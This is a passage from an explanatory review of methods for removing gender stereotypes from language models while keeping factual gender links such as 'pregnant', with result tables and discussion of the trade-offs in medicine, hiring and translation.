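"Pregnant" has lost about a quarter of its health component and now leans slightly male. Someone compiling the word lists could reduce this distortion by adding words such as "prostate" and "sperm" to the male group until both groups have about the same amount of medical content. The groups don't have to match word for word.

A balanced LEACE still removes the factual gender of "pregnant" along with the stereotype of "nurse". *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses this by adding a second label. Its method, SPLICE, erases every linear trace of one label while keeping the vectors' covariance with the other, distorting the vectors as little as possible. In experiments with language models, it affected stereotypical bias and preserved factual gender. The second label could mark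 "pregnant" as female without pairing it with another word.

This can't work if the fact and the stereotype lie along exactly the same direction, because no matrix can both delete a direction and keep it. If the two directions are merely close, a matrix exists, but it distorts other things. In two dimensions, let $\theta$ be the angle between the stereotype's direction and the fact's direction. A matrix that deletes the first and preserves the second has to stretch anything at right angles to the stereotype by

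$$\frac{1}{\sin\theta}$$

There is no stretching at 90 degrees, but the factor is 2 at 30 degrees and nearly 6 at 10 degrees. How well any method of this type can work therefore depends on how the model stores the two kinds of gender.

### Finding the two signals with probes

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to measure this in BERT and in ELECTRA, a similar model. They used sentences with two blanks, such as "[noun] examined the farmer for injuries because [pronoun] was caring". They filled in only the noun, with "nurse" or "doctor", to see how a stereotype changes the model's vector for the missing pronoun, and only the pronoun to see how factual gender changes its vector for the missing noun. They then subtracted the vector produced when both blanks were empty, leaving only the effect of the added word.

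They then trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's vectors. The probe rotates the vectors into new coordinates, using the same rotation for stereotype and factual gender, and learns a separate set of scaling factors for each. The factors $s^b$ show how much each new dimension matters for predicting the stereotype, and $s^f$ show how much it matters for predicting factual gender. Stereotype information occupied between 18 and 80 dimensions, depending on the model, and some of these also contained factual gender information.

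The simpler of their two filters deletes every dimension that matters for the stereotype. The gender-preserving filter makes an exception for dimension $j$ if

$$|s^f_j| > |s^b_j|$$

To test the filters, they measured how far naming a person's job or role shifted the model's preference between "he" and "she". They squared these shifts and averaged them over 104 neutral nouns, where the ideal is 0, and over 26 gendered nouns such as "queen" and "policeman", where the score should stay high. These are the results of filtering the last layer:

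| Model | Filter | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 0.504 | 6.177 |
| BERT-base | Simple | 0.136 | 2.914 |
| BERT-base | Gender-preserving | 0.184 | 3.780 |
| BERT-large | None | 0.099 | 1.363 |
| BERT-large | Simple | 0.051 | 0.701 |
| BERT-large | Gender-preserving | 0.057 | 1.156 |
| ELECTRA | None | 0.367 | 1.360 |
| ELECTRA | Simple | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| ELECTRA | Gender-preserving | 0.186 | 0.901 |

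The gender-preserving filter is more selective, especially on ELECTRA, where the simple filter removed nearly all the gender from words like "queen". But it still weakens the gender of gendered nouns in every model. Because the scores are squares, the BERT-base figures correspond to a drop in the typical shift of about 40% for neutral nouns and 22% for gendered ones.

The gender-preserving filter had mixed results in a test on real paragraphs, where models had to fill in a pronoun for someone whose name usually revealed their gender. Applying the filter to ELECTRA's last layer raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 70.0%, perhaps by removing misleading stereotypes. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 65.9%, with most of the loss on women's pronouns.

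This method doesn't use a hand-sorted word list, so nobody has to remember to include "pregnant". What counts as factual depends on the training sentences, where factual gender comes only from pronouns. The filter will mostly preserve the gender information in "pregnant" if the word affects the model's vectors along the same dimensions as "she", but will remove it if those dimensions are the same as for "nurse". Limisiewicz and Mareček could have tested this with their own measure by comparing the model's preference for "he" or "she" with and without "pregnant" in the sentence. They note that the method could extend to words other than nouns, but they didn't try this.

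### Erasing stereotype dimensions and keeping factual ones

In 2025, Limisiewicz and colleagues brought the same aim to larger models with 2DAMA, which edits a model's weights. Within each layer, a part called the feed-forward network turns an incoming vector $U$ into an outgoing vector $V$. 2DAMA treats this step as multiplication by a matrix $S$ and looks for a replacement $M$ that gives nearly the same output but has no linear link to the stereotype signal $Z_b$:

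$$\min_M\ \mathbb{E}\,\|MU - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(MU, Z_b) = 0$$

The solution is the LEACE eraser multiplied by the old matrix:

$$M = (I - W^{+} P\, W)\,S$$

So far, this would damage factual gender too. Limisiewicz and colleagues proved that it wouldn't if the two signals occupied directions at right angles to each other and were independent given the model's vectors, but they consider that unlikely in a real model. Instead, they split the signals into separate dimensions and compare each dimension's covariance with the stereotype, $c_b$, with its covariance with factual gender, $c_f$. In effect, the eraser spares a dimension if

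$$c_b < t\,c_f$$

They mostly set the threshold $t$ at 0.05, so they keep a dimension only if its link to the stereotype is less than a twentieth as strong as its link to factual gender.

The stereotype signal comes from 219 professions without factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues put each one into 11 templates such as "The [profession] laughed because", which makes 2,409 prompts. For the factual signal, they put 26 gendered words into the same templates, making 286 prompts. They describe these words as 13 pairs, such as "king" and "queen", although the list they print has 23. All the printed words have partners, and none concerns pregnancy or anatomy.

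They edited 12 of the upper layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method erased 304 to 782 dimensions per layer and preserved 12 to 22. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in every layer, but it also removed 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender, which the method was designed to keep.

The effect on the model's predictions was milder. The table uses the scores from the earlier formula for "he" and "she", where $a_s$ is the effect of the stereotype and $a_f$ is that of the word's meaning. The middle row for each model shows the same kind of edit without the step that spares factual dimensions.

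| Model | Version | $a_s$ | $a_f$ | $a_f / a_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | Erasing only | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | Erasing only | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
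| Llama 3 8B | Erasing only | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

2DAMA roughly halved the effect of stereotypes and reduced the effect of factual gender by 36% to 40%. It kept more factual gender than erasing alone, but it also kept more of the stereotype. The ratio in the last column is a fairer measure of how well a method separates the two. By that measure, the sparing step helped slightly on the larger Llama 2, made almost no difference on the smaller one, and made results worse on Llama 3. General ability hardly changed. For example, the larger Llama 2's perplexity rose from 19.68 to 19.90.

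Translation gives a better reason to protect factual gender, because a German or Czech translator has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "doctor" even when the English doesn't specify gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, and measured two gaps in how accurately it chose the gender, both of which would ideally be zero. The stereotype gap is the difference in accuracy between people in jobs expected for their gender and people in unexpected ones, and the gender gap is the difference between men and women.

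| Language | Version | Stereotype gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| German | Erasing only | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| German | 2DAMA, $t$ = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| German | 2DAMA, $t$ = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 |
| Czech | Original | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Czech | Erasing only | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, $t$ = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, $t$ = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Erasing alone made the model fairer about jobs but much less equal in its treatment of men and women. Sparing some factual dimensions reversed the second effect in German and partly reversed it in Czech. At the higher threshold, the German results favoured women instead. At the lower threshold, the quality of translation from English fell slightly, from 86.7 to 85.1 for German and from 89.7 to 88.5 for Czech.

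With the published prompts, the gender of "pregnant" survives only if the model represents it along the few dimensions it uses for "king" and "queen". But the algebra doesn't need pairs, so someone could add factual prompts such as "The pregnant patient laughed because" and balance them with prompts about a patient with prostate cancer. People would still have to choose the prompts, but they would need a few dozen examples instead of a complete list of gendered words.

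### Correcting one stereotype at a time

Chen and colleagues, who built BiaScope, developed FAST, a method that targets a list of stereotypes and leaves everything else unchanged as far as possible. Each stereotype consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Mom" + "is more likely to" + "take care of the child". Each has a counterfactual version that changes either the group or the description, for instance from "Mom" to "Dad".

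The first step in FAST is to find the layer that contributes most to the stereotype, by running the model three times. Suppose the first two runs give "take care of the child" a probability of 0.30 after "Mom" and 0.10 after "Dad". The third run keeps "Dad" but restores one layer's internal state from the "Mom" run. If the probability rises to 0.25, that layer accounts for 0.15 of the original 0.20 gap. In BERT, the last layer had by far the largest average effect.

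The program then adds a small network to that layer and freezes the rest of the model:

$$\mathrm{FFN}'(h) = \mathrm{FFN}(h) + \mathrm{Act}(hK'^{\top})V'$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, FFN is its existing feed-forward network, and $\mathrm{Act}$ is a simple nonlinear function. Only $K'$ and $V'$ change during training. In BERT, they have about 1.6 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the whole model.

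Training uses three losses. One narrows the gap between each stereotype $k_i$ and its counterfactual $k_i'$:

$$L_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|P(k_i) - P(k_i')\big|$$

The other two compare the edited model's predictions with those of the original, where $D_{KL}$ again measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$L_{s1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid p_i),\,P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid p_i)\big) \qquad L_{s2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid p_i'),\,P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid p_i')\big)$$

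$L_{s1}$ covers all the possible continuations of the stereotype's own prompt $p_i$, such as "Mom is more likely to". $L_{s2}$ does the same for a plain prompt $p_i'$ such as "Mom is". The total is

$$L = L_e + 40\,L_{s1} + 0.1\,L_{s2}$$

$L_{s2}$ happens to protect "pregnant" directly, without anyone having to list it. The word could follow "Mom is", so any change in its probability there adds to the loss. The protection still depends on the people who collect stereotypes, because training could change that probability if they listed a statement about pregnancy. The method needs a counterfactual for each stereotype but none for the facts.

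On BERT, FAST brought the StereoSet gender score from 60.28 to 51.16, close to the ideal of 50, with a retention score of 95.83. If the retention test has about 48 statements, as the scores suggest, FAST changed two answers. Without $L_{s1}$, one of the losses that hold predictions steady, retention dropped to 43.75, lower than with any other method Chen and colleagues tested on BERT. FAST also reduced bias on reworded versions of the stereotypes, so it hadn't just memorised the originals.

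A method can get a high retention score by changing very little. ROME, a general method for editing facts in models, scored 97.22 this way but left the StereoSet score at 60.02. On BERT, FAST's two scores are much better overall than ROME's. FAST did less well on other models, with retention scores of 82.14 on GPT-2 and 78.57 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest model in the study. More than a fifth of Llama 2's answers about facts changed, and its StereoSet score was still 55.70.

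FAST also depends on people thinking of every stereotype. A stereotype missing from the list stays in the model unless it resembles a listed one. Hard debiasing instead removes the gender of any word missing from its list of gendered words, which is the riskier error for facts about the body.

### What each method needs

| Method | What people supply | Are pairs necessary? | What happens to "pregnant" if nobody mentions it |
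|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Bollegala | Four sets of words and a list of pairs | Yes, for the gender direction | Depends on which listed words it resembles |
| INLP | Two labelled groups | No, though "he" and "she" labelled the words | Loses its gender |
| LEACE | Two labelled groups | No | Loses its gender |
| SPLICE | One label to erase and one to keep | No | Keeps its gender only as far as it shares directions with the kept label |
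| Limisiewicz and Mareček | Sentences with professions and pronouns | Only pronouns | Keeps its gender if it acts like "she" |
| 2DAMA | Prompts with professions and prompts with gendered words | No, but the published prompts use them | Keeps its gender if it acts like "queen" |
| FAST | Individual stereotypes with counterfactuals | One counterfactual per stereotype | Mostly stays as it was |

### How separate the two signals are

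All the methods that try to keep factual gender assume that a model stores it at least partly apart from stereotypes. The 2DAMA experiments support this most directly. In the layers Limisiewicz and colleagues examined, a few dimensions were strongly linked to factual gender, while the stereotype was spread thinly over hundreds. In the probes of BERT and ELECTRA, some dimensions also mattered more for one signal than for the other.

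Veloso and Schütze's experiment with switched-off neurons, in which Llama lost facts along with stereotypes, seems to contradict this. But two signals can share all their neurons and still be separable. Imagine two neurons, and suppose that a stereotype makes both more active while factual gender makes one more active and the other less:

$$\text{stereotype} = (1,\ 1) \qquad \text{fact} = (1,\ -1)$$

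Switching off either neuron damages the stereotype and factual gender signals equally. Removing the direction (1, 1) removes the whole stereotype signal and leaves the factual one unchanged, because the two directions are at right angles. Switching off neurons is therefore a poor way to debias a model, but its failure doesn't show that a more precise edit would fail.

The more precise edits have had only partial success. 2DAMA works with directions, and it still erased more than half of the factual covariance in the layers it edited. Part of this loss came from the low threshold that Limisiewicz and colleagues chose in order to remove as much bias as possible. But the threshold would hardly matter if the stereotypical and factual signals were cleanly separate, and in their tests it controlled a trade-off between removing stereotypes and keeping facts. FAST doesn't rely on gender directions,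 yet its retention score on Llama 2 suggests a similar overlap. The most likely explanation is that the two signals are distinct but separated by a fairly narrow angle, so a method can weaken stereotypes more than facts but can't remove stereotypes without also damaging facts.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns words like "king" and "she". "Pregnant" could be easier to separate from stereotypes than these words, because it indicates a person's sex through a fact about the body. It could also be harder, because models may have learned that fact from the same sort of co-occurrence that links "nurse" with women. A researcher with access to an edited model could check this quickly by measuring how the edit changes the probabilities of "he" and "she" after "My neighbour is pregnant, and".

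## When the link between a word and a sex should be kept

A check like that would show how strongly an edited model links "pregnant" with women, but not how strong the link should be, which researchers disagree about.

### The dispute over pregnancy

Chen and colleagues, who built BiaScope, give the example of a sentence about who gives birth to a child, with "mom" and "dad" as the possible answers. They argue that a debiasing method that makes both answers equally likely "biologically misrepresents factual differences" and produces nonsense.

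The sentence "he is pregnant" can be true. Some trans men, who are men recorded as female at birth, become pregnant, and so do some non-binary people, whose gender is neither simply male nor simply female. A model that rules out "he is pregnant" will misgender a pregnant trans man, or refer to him as a gender he isn't.

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) argues that models do harm when they conflate gender with sex characteristics. It criticises Bolukbasi and colleagues for deliberately keeping the analogy that matches "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer, because the analogy implies that nobody with ovaries can be "he". Equalising strengthens this point, since it makes a badly matched pair more strongly gendered than before.

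They add that the link can also hurt women who aren't transgender. If being a woman means being able to conceive, a woman who can't have children, or doesn't want them, seems to fall short. But this objection concerns a different probability from the one Chen and colleagues defend:

$$P(\text{woman}\mid\text{pregnant}) \approx 1 \qquad P(\text{pregnant}\mid\text{woman}) \ll 1$$

Nearly all pregnant people are women, but most women aren't pregnant at any given time. A language model can learn the first fact without overestimating how often women are pregnant. Fixed word vectors are worse at this, because the similarity between "pregnant" and "woman" is the same in both directions.

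Most research on gender bias leaves gender undefined and so avoids the dispute. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, surveyed 176 papers on bias in language technology. According to Hafner and colleagues, more than 93% of those papers treated gender as having two categories. Only 7% gave a definition that included transgender or non-binary people, and more than half of those didn't carry it through into their analysis. Calado, in *Some Myths About Bias*, makes the related criticism that word-vector methods idealise the relation between genders as symmetrical. Gendered words without a counterpart show most plainly that it isn't.

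Hafner and colleagues also measured how strongly 16 openly available models connect bodies with genders. They gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probabilities of seven continuations, including "a man", "a woman", "transgender" and "nonbinary". The ten sex characteristics included a uterus and a prostate. To find out how much the body part matters to a gender word $g$, they compared the same word in two contexts:

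$$\log P(g\mid\text{uterus}) - \log P(g\mid\text{prostate})$$

A positive score means that mentioning a uterus makes the word more likely. The word's overall frequency cancels out. "A woman" usually scored above zero and "a man" below it, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models. In the two largest, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the most likely continuation was the traditional one for all ten characteristics.

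Hafner and colleagues regard the stronger link in larger models as a harm. But larger models predict text better, and nearly everyone described as having a uterus in that text is presumably a woman, so some of the increase just reflects their greater accuracy.

Another of their results can't be explained that way. They compared the gender words with 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". One model, T5-3B, consistently gave all five transgender and non-binary terms a lower probability than the typical noun. Mixtral did the same for three of them, including "genderfluid", even though that word describes some people with a uterus and "windscreen" describes none.

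### A strong link that context can override

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. BiaScope records only which answer a model rates more likely, so a model can pass by rating "mom" higher while still giving some probability to a father who gave birth. A model that treated "he" and "she" as equally likely would still misgender a pregnant man about half the time. To avoid this, it would have to use what the text says about him.

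This suggests keeping the link as a default that context can override. After "My neighbour is pregnant, and", the model should strongly favour "she", but if the text has already said that the neighbour is a man, it should use "he". Limisiewicz and colleagues similarly think chatbots should keep using a person's preferred pronouns once those have been specified.

A strong link and an override are mathematically compatible. Suppose, as in the earlier counts, that text about pregnant people uses "she" 49 times as often as "he". A story then says that Sam, who is pregnant, uses "he". Writers sometimes make mistakes, so suppose this statement is 1,000 times as likely about someone who uses "he" as about someone who uses "she". Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

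$$\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})} = \frac{49}{1}\times\frac{1}{1000} \approx 0.05$$

"He" now has a probability of about 95%, although the link between pregnancy and women is as strong as before. But if the link had been 10,000 to 1, "she" would still be ten times as likely as "he", and the model would misgender Sam. If the model had given "he" a probability of zero, no amount of evidence could change its prediction. The safer rule is to use a stated pronoun whatever the prior odds.

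Older models often failed to follow a stated pronoun even when nothing in the sentence conflicted with it. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for his appointment. [blank] was feeling sick." They used 919 names that are common to both sexes or only weakly tied to one. This is how often BERT's first choice was the matching pronoun:

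| Pronoun in the first sentence | Correct pronoun in the second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| his | he | 86.1% |
| her | she | 78.5% |
| their | they | 52.1% |
| xir | xe | 0% |
| zir | ze | 0% |

"Xe" and "ze" are newer pronouns that some non-binary people use, and neither is in BERT's vocabulary. Current chat models would very likely do much better on the first three rows. A harder version would end with "was pregnant" instead of "was feeling sick", so that the stated pronoun sometimes conflicted with the usual link.

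Debiasing can also weaken this ability. When Qin and colleagues retrained a model to balance "he" and "she", it almost stopped responding to "his" and "her" elsewhere in the sentence. Such a model would misgender both pregnant women and pregnant men.

"They" avoids the choice between "he" and "she", but software handles it less well. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) tested three grammar-correction programs. The programs' scores fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when the text used "they" for one person. Typical errors were changing "their" to "his" in "I asked Alex their phone number" and changing "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists".

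Lund and colleagues also describe how Cao and Daumé tested systems on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. The best system scored 34.3% on texts about non-binary people, where 35% of the pronouns were singular "they", and 60% on a standard test. The two sets of texts differ in other ways, so pronouns may not account for the whole gap. Still, adding sentences like "They are pregnant" to the training text, as suggested earlier, would help less if the model took "they" to mean several people.

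### Medicine

A doctor who prescribes a drug that can harm a fetus needs to know whether the patient could be pregnant. The patient's gender is good evidence, but the answer depends on the patient's body.

Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. One commented that "healthcare requires engaging with gender history as well as identity". Respondents also worried that a program might deny an insurance claim because the diagnosis didn't match the patient's recorded gender. The sample was small and all but two respondents were white, so the survey is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

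Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients recorded as male, and 200 of them have a uterus. A program that rules out a uterus for every patient recorded as male is right for 99.8% of them and wrong for the other 200. If the program is used to choose whom to ask about pregnancy before an X-ray, it will leave out all 200, including any who are pregnant.

Removing gender from medical words wouldn't fix this problem, because the program needs to link pregnancy with having a uterus and prostate cancer with not having one. Those links should stay as strong as possible. The link from "he" to "no uterus" should be a default that the patient's record can override. Better, the hospital could record organs separately from gender, so the program wouldn't have to infer them.

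If a patient's note reads "He is 14 weeks pregnant", a program should generally treat this as correct or flag it for a person to check. A rewriting program trained to remove unlikely words might instead change "he" to "she", which misgenders the patient, or "pregnant" to something more common, which could be dangerous.

The same program may also contain stereotypes that should be removed. Hafner and colleagues tested 110 illnesses and found that, compared with "a man", models consistently associated transgender and non-binary people more with mental than with physical illness. A program with that bias could attribute a patient's abdominal pain to anxiety. Debiasing would have to remove that association while keeping another association with gender, possibly for the same patient.

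### Hiring

A recruiter shouldn't use an applicant's sex, so the usual precaution is to remove names and pronouns. But "maternity leave" reveals the applicant's sex just as clearly. The phrase is a proxy, a piece of information that stands in for another, and it causes trouble here because its link to sex is accurate.

Hiding it takes more than deleting a word. Imagine 1,000 CVs, half of them from women. Sixty women list maternity leave and 15 men list paternity leave. Another 40 women and 45 men have unexplained gaps in their employment. The table shows what a recruiter could infer from each way of presenting the leave:

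| What the CV shows | Women | Men | Chance that the applicant is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maternity leave" | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| "Parental leave" for both sexes | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| An unexplained gap | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |

The figures are invented, but the problem is general. Changing the wording only weakens the clue to the applicant's sex, and deleting the phrase makes a legitimate absence look suspicious. Removing the dates as well would hide the gap, but also how long each applicant had worked. Even a program that couldn't infer anyone's sex might give lower scores to people who had taken leave.

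Removing the link between maternity leave and women is a reasonable aim for a hiring model that scores applicants, and Karvonen and Marks had some success with it by adjusting a model's internal gender signal. But the program that prepares the CVs needs the link to recognise that "maternity leave" reveals an applicant's sex and should be taken out. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a model has to represent the association between women and shopping to recognise it as a stereotype, even though the association may seem harmful.

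### Translation

In translation, a word like "pregnant" may be the only clue to someone's gender. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so a translator working into English has to pick a pronoun for "O hamile", which means that someone is pregnant. Without other information, "She is pregnant" is the best guess.

In the example that Limisiewicz and colleagues give, a translator working into German has to choose between "der Arzt" for a male doctor and "die Ärztin" for a female one. For "The doctor is pregnant", the stereotype about doctors favours "der Arzt", but the pregnancy favours "die Ärztin". Debiasing that removed both influences would leave the model with no basis for choosing the more likely translation, "die Ärztin". If an earlier sentence had called the doctor a man, "der Arzt" would be correct.

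Google Translate has dealt with a similar ambiguity by showing more than one answer. Wang and colleagues describe it translating the Turkish "o bir doktor" as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". For "O hamile", it could put "She is pregnant" first and offer "They are pregnant" and "He is pregnant" as alternatives. This works when a person reads the translation and can choose, but not when another program uses the result automatically.

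Respondents to a survey by Dev and colleagues thought translation could do the most serious harm of the three language tasks covered. In one of their scenarios, a translation program uses masculine words in a medical document for a non-binary person recorded as female at birth, so nobody asks about pregnancy before prescribing a new drug. The translation in this case is wrong, but a correct one could have the same result for a trans man, so the clinic also has to stop treating a masculine word as proof that someone can't be pregnant.

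### Whether current models can tell when sex matters

In all three uses, a system has to encode a difference and also determine whether it should matter. This matches Wang and colleagues' distinction between questions of fact and questions of value. Who is more likely to be pregnant is a question of fact, and whether a recruiter should take pregnancy into account is a question of value. They classify many bias tests as neither, because a prompt like "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

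Half of the questions in their own test call for treating two groups differently. One is about which item a clothing shop that bans headwear could forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

They tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest on two older tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. On the new questions, these two seldom scored above 0.75, while random guessing would score about 0.33. Models with better general knowledge were better at limiting different treatment to the questions that called for it (the CtxtAware score), but no better at noticing the differences that mattered (the DiffAware score).

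While telling models to be unbiased could make them overlook real differences, telling them to pay attention to differences had the opposite fault. Suppose that in one set of 2,000 questions, a model picks the right group on 700 of the 1,000 where groups differ and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the other 1,000. A new prompt raises these numbers to 850 and 500:

$$\text{DiffAware: } \frac{700}{1000} = 0.70 \;\to\; \frac{850}{1000} = 0.85 \qquad \text{CtxtAware: } \frac{700}{900} \approx 0.78 \;\to\; \frac{850}{1350} \approx 0.63$$

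The model detects more real differences but also more irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues found this trade-off with all three prompts they tried, mainly on questions of value.

Newer models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, which groups should get extra help to enter particular occupations. When the right answer was to help one group, the model chose that group 76.8% of the time. That fell to 4.8% after a follow-up message asked it to make sure its answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes.

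Having the model first decide whether group membership was relevant raised the figure to 89.7%. But its accuracy over all the questions in this set fell from 60.4% to 51.9%, because it judged group membership relevant in 96.7% of them, when it was relevant in only half. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct decision for each question, accuracy rose to 85.9%, so the model could apply the distinction fairly well once it was given. On two of the other three question sets, however, supplying the decision made little difference.

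These are contested questions of value, and whether pregnancy is relevant to a prescription may well be easier for a model to judge. A medical version of the test by Wang and colleagues could include questions about which of two patients might need a prostate examination, where sex usually matters, and which might need an eye test, where it doesn't. It should also include patients whose records contradict the usual assumption, such as a woman with a prostate, to check that the model follows the record.
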